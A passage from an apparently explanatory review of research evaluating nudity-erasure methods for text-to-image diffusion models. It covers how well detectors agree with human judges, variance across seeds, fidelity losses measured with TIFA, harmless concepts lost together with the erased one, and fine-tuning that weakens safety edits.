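The table shows the share of images that each judge flagged as containing nudity. The detectors scored 4,000 images per method, from 200 prompts. Five annotators judged 2,000 images per method, from 100 prompts. ACE, EAP and RECELER are other concept-erasure methods.

| Generator | NudeNet | Open-NSFW2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
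| Unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 67.5% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| ESD | 5.3% | 12.8% | 24.0% |
| ESD with adaptive sampling | 2.3% | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| ACE | 5.7% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| ACE with adaptive sampling | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| EAP | 9.9% | 28.6% | 37.0% |
| EAP with adaptive sampling | 6.9% | 16.0% | 18.6% |
| RECELER | 6.3% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| RECELER with adaptive sampling | 2.6% | 8.2% | 21.8% |

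If adaptive sampling had mainly taught the generator to evade NudeNet, the improvement would be large when measured by NudeNet and small when judged by people. For ESD, the improvement was larger when judged by people, with nudity falling by 89%, compared with 56% when measured by NudeNet and 61% by Open-NSFW2. RECELER is the exception. Its reductions were 59% by NudeNet and 53% by Open-NSFW2 but only 34% when judged by people, so part of its gain may appear only in detector scores.

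Two further tests suggest that the method doesn't depend on NudeNet's peculiarities. When CLIP replaced NudeNet as the guide for ESD, Open-NSFW2 found 210 failures instead of 201. In the other test, noise added to the images before NudeNet scored them cut its average confidence on nude images from 0.77 to 0.25. That left 308 failures, still well below the 510 for ordinary ESD.

The results for ordinary ESD are more worrying, even though its training used no detector. ESD removed 92% of the nudity according to NudeNet, but 73% according to human judges. The human study used fewer prompts, so the comparison is rough, but NudeNet and the human judges agreed much more closely on the unmodified generator. ESD may leave partial or blurred nudity that people notice but NudeNet fails to detect. Komaei Koma and colleagues write that the human assessments closely match their automatic results, which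 is fair for the ranking of the methods but not for how much nudity remains.

### What more seeds reveal

Researchers often test each prompt with a single seed, the number that fixes the random noise from which an image starts. Komaei Koma and colleagues argue that this creates a "safety illusion", because an erased concept can return when the seed changes.

Testing ESD with one seed per prompt gave a reasonable estimate of its average failure rate. NudeNet detected 9 failures with one seed per prompt and 212 with twenty, but most of that increase comes from testing twenty times as many images. The failure rates are 9/200 = 4.5% and 212/4,000 = 5.3%. Chance alone could explain the difference, since a rate measured on 200 images has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With Open-NSFW2, the rate falls slightly, from 14.0% to 12.75%.

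Testing with more seeds helps identify risky prompts. On the first seed, Open-NSFW2 found no nudity in ESD's images for 172 of the 200 prompts, so those prompts would have seemed safe in a single-seed test. With twenty other seeds, 7% of the images from those prompts contained nudity. These images, about 240 in total, made up nearly half of all ESD's failures.

The chance of getting a nude image rises with the number of versions a user requests. If every image had a 7% chance of nudity, a set of twenty would have a 77% chance (1 − 0.93²⁰) of containing at least one nude image. With adaptive sampling, the rate for such prompts falls to 2%, and the chance for a set of twenty falls to 33%. The real chances for a set are probably lower, because failures cluster in the riskier prompts.

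The paper also warns that nudity can return in up to 55% of images. That figure comes from Forget-Me-Not, a method that had already failed on 152 of the 200 prompts with the first seed, so the figure is weak evidence of how often nudity returns with methods that work.

### Can the generator still draw harmless things?

FID and CLIPScore can miss mistakes such as a wrong number of objects. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested safer generators with TIFA (Text-to-Image Faithfulness evaluation with Question Answering), which has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions about what the pictures should contain. For a prompt about three golden retrievers, the questions might include "What animals are in the picture?" and "How many are there?" A vision-language model answers from the picture, and the score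 is the percentage of correct answers.

The table includes methods for Stable Diffusion v1.4. DES, Safe-CLIP and AdvUnlearn retrain the text encoder, while RECE, MACE and STEREO erase concepts. SAGE is the researchers' own method. Caption match is again multiplied by 100. The last column gives NudeNet's average failure rate over four adversarial prompt sets and the sexual prompts from I2P.

| Method | TIFA | TIFA, food only | Caption match | FID | Unsafe images |
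|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76.3 | 84.1 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6% |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 83.5 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2% |
| RECE | 74.8 | 80.2 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 73.9 | 82.3 | 25.5 | 21.85 | 59.8% |
| DES | 71.6 | 71.1 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 79.4 | 24.6 | 21.69 | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 68.7 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 62.6 | 54.9 | 23.8 | 24.87 | 7.4% |
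| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 58.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1% |

DES is the clearest example of damage that FID and caption match largely miss. Its FID is better than the unmodified generator's and its caption match is only 1 point lower, but its TIFA score, which measures how accurately images follow their prompts, is 4.7 points lower. On food, the TIFA score is 13 points lower, even though DES was meant to remove sexual content.

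The case against CLIPScore is weaker than the paper suggests. CLIPScore ranks the methods in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between DES and Safe Latent Diffusion. It reflects the damage, but a serious loss looks negligible on its scale. A fall of about 1 point, like the one Vysotskyi and colleagues measured after training against a nudity classifier, may therefore deserve more concern than it usually gets. CLIPScore also doesn't show which categories were damaged. For DES, it stayed near 0.30 in every category, including food. FID is more misleading, since it ranks DES above the unmodified generator.

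### Why details disappear

Yousaf and colleagues trace the losses to the text encoder. Methods that retrain it usually try to keep each harmless prompt's embedding close to its original position separately, which doesn't protect the differences between prompts. Suppose the embeddings of two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.90. If each moves towards the other but keeps a similarity of 0.98 to its original position, the similarity between them rises to 0.999. The generator then receives almost the same input for both prompts and could confuse two dogs with three.

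The researchers measure this loss of variety with the spread of B embeddings z_i around their average z̄:

S = (1/B) × Σ ‖z_i − z̄‖²

In the example, the spread falls from 0.05 to less than 0.001. On the TIFA prompts, DES kept 80% of the original spread and AdvUnlearn kept about 72%. The researchers also compare each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after training, dividing the number of neighbours that appear in both lists by the number of distinct neighbours across the two lists. If three of five neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43.

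Within DES, the categories that lost more spread or more neighbours also lost more on TIFA (correlations of −0.86 and −0.90 between what remained and the TIFA loss), but there are only 11 categories. Neighbour overlap also explains little of the difference between methods, since it is 0.52 for DES and 0.50 for AdvUnlearn, yet their TIFA scores differ by 8.5 points. Changes to the encoder can't explain the smaller losses from Safe Latent Diffusion, which doesn't change the encoder.

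SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization) adds two terms to DES's training loss. One is max(0, S_original − S_new), which penalises any loss of spread. The other is 1 minus the correlation between each prompt's similarities to its 15 nearest neighbours before and after training.

Restoring the old structure can also restore old associations with nudity. SAGE therefore adds the embedding of "nudity" to each harmless prompt's new embedding before it compares similarities. Without this step, the average unsafe rate in a smaller test rose from 1.1% to 4.3%.

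The spread term alone raised DES's TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5, and the neighbour term alone raised it to 76.0. Using both gave 75.4 and produced fewer unsafe images than the neighbour term alone (1.2% versus 1.7%). These experiments support the explanation better than the correlations do, because the researchers changed the geometry and fidelity improved. The new terms may also help by keeping the encoder closer to the original.

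On Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE lost 3.4 TIFA points and AlignGuard lost 3.2, so SAGE had no advantage in fidelity. However, only 12.2% of SAGE's images were unsafe, compared with 36.5% of AlignGuard's.

### Harmless concepts that vanish with harmful ones

Some of the most important losses are of things that often appear alongside the erased content. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, found that erasing nudity can stop a generator from drawing people properly, even for the prompt "A person". (This is not the Kim group that developed the safe denoiser.) Erasing Van Gogh's style can remove stars, and erasing the tench, a freshwater fish, can remove fresh water.

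The CARE score measures whether the generator can still draw a harmless concept. The generator creates images from prompts that include the concept, and CLIP compares each image with the concept's name and 80 unrelated object names. The score is the share of images for which CLIP ranks the concept's name first.

STEREO's images contained no detected nudity on the ordinary test prompts, but a generator that can barely draw people would get the same result. The unmodified generator scores 0.97 for "person". After nudity erasure, the score is 0.89 with ESD, 0.36 with AdvUnlearn and 0.11 with STEREO. General fidelity measures can miss this loss. AdvUnlearn and MACE have almost the same caption match on COCO (0.293), but MACE scores 0.95 for "person". MACE did badly on TIFA, however, so a generator that still draws people may lose other details.

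The CARE score agrees well with human counts of images that contain the concept (correlation 0.905). STEREO's low score partly reflects poor image quality, because its images contain figures that are barely recognisable. A check with a different image–text model, SigLIP, is less reassuring. Kim and colleagues write that the ranking stays the same and AdvUnlearn remains the weakest, but their table gives AdvUnlearn the highest SigLIP score, 0.80. Either the table has a misprint or the ranking depends on which image–text model is used.

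The same paper also proposes a remedy, ReCARE, which uses CLIP to find words that match images of the target, then discards those too close to the target, such as "naked", and those unrelated to it. During training, one loss term keeps the generator's predictions for the remaining words close to its original predictions. ReCARE scores 0.94 for "person", again with no detected nudity on the ordinary test prompts.

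### Does the gain last?

People often fine-tune a released generator to draw in a new style, and the extra training can weaken earlier safety changes. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, tested this with Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a method that directly changes a generator's attention parameters. They used UCE to remove unsafe concepts, then fine-tuned the generator on 1,220 captioned images from the manga series Naruto. They tried LoRA, a variant called DoRA, and full fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters.

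They considered automatic detectors too unreliable, so they then generated images for 50 I2P prompts and asked people to label them. Agreement between the annotators was substantial (Fleiss' kappa 0.717). Stable Diffusion's built-in filter turned some images black, so the annotators could not judge those.

| Version of Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
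| Original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| After the safety edit | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Edit, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Edit, then full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Edit, then DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The increase after LoRA is the most convincing. Even if all seven black images from the edited generator were unsafe, its total of unsafe images would be 9, below the 11 after LoRA (leaving aside the undecided images). The increases after full fine-tuning and DoRA are less certain because the filter stopped blacking out images and may only have exposed unsafe ones it had hidden before.

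The comparison is cleaner for FLUX, which produced no black images. The edit lowered the number of unsafe images from 11 to 3. After fine-tuning, the edited version produced 7 and an unedited version produced 9, so the reduction shrank from eight images to two. With only 50 prompts, the rise from 3 to 7 could be chance.

He et al. conclude that DoRA reverses edits most strongly, and they recommend lighter methods such as LoRA for preserving them. They base this on edits that don't target unsafe content, such as balancing men and women in pictures of professions. LoRA was the worst at preserving edits that do target it, and DoRA was the best, so LoRA is not a reliable way to preserve a safety edit.

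The cause is unclear. The researchers suggest that parameters involved in the Naruto style may also carry information about nudity. In one example with DoRA, a man who was clothed after the edit appeared topless by training step 800, just as the new style became prominent. Alternatively, the edit may redirect particular text embeddings, and fine-tuning the text encoder may change those embeddings so that the edit no longer applies to them.

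For unsafe content, the researchers tested only one editing method and fine-tuned only on the Naruto images, so the results can't show how long the gains from SafeDiffusion-R1 or AlignGuard would last. Guidance during generation has some advantage because fine-tuning can't remove it from the software, but fine-tuning can change the predictions that guidance relies on. A developer who fine-tunes a safer generator should therefore test its safety again, whichever method made it safer.

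### What a convincing evaluation would contain

The detector that judges the results should play no part in training, steering or choosing settings. Yousaf and colleagues chose the number of neighbours in SAGE using samples from the same prompt sets they used to report its safety. The average unsafe rate was 1.1% with 15 neighbours, 3.3% with 20, 1.4% with 50 and 4.1% with 75. This irregular pattern looks more like chance than a real optimum at 15, so the result at 15, the chosen setting, may somewhat overstate SAGE's safety.

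People should also check a random sample of images, including ones the detector did not flag. Suppose the detector correctly flags 5% of images and people find nudity in 4% of the rest. The true rate is then 5% + 0.95 × 4% = 8.8%. Without the human check, the developer would report 5%.

Evaluations should test each prompt with many seeds and report both the average failure rate and how failures are spread across prompts. Large samples matter most when a method appears perfect, because a true failure rate of about 1.5% can still produce no failures in 200 independent images. It also helps to repeat the training, as Komaei Koma and colleagues did, averaging their main results over ten runs.

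Fidelity tests should check objects, numbers, attributes and relations, as TIFA does, and include the harmless concepts closest to the erased one. For nudity, these include clothed people, swimmers and medical drawings. Evaluations should report both safety and fidelity by category, since an average can hide a 13-point loss on food or the fact that a method reduces nudity but not violence.

Adversarial prompt sets are a useful addition, but results from different papers may not be comparable even when the benchmark has the same name. Komaei Koma and colleagues report a 76.4% failure rate for ESD on UnlearnDiffAtk, while Kim and colleagues report 3.7%. A developer choosing between methods would have to run them all under the same conditions.

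Automatic objectives can spare people from labelling images for training, but someone still has to look at the results to evaluate them. The human check in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* covered 20,000 images, many of them showing nudity.
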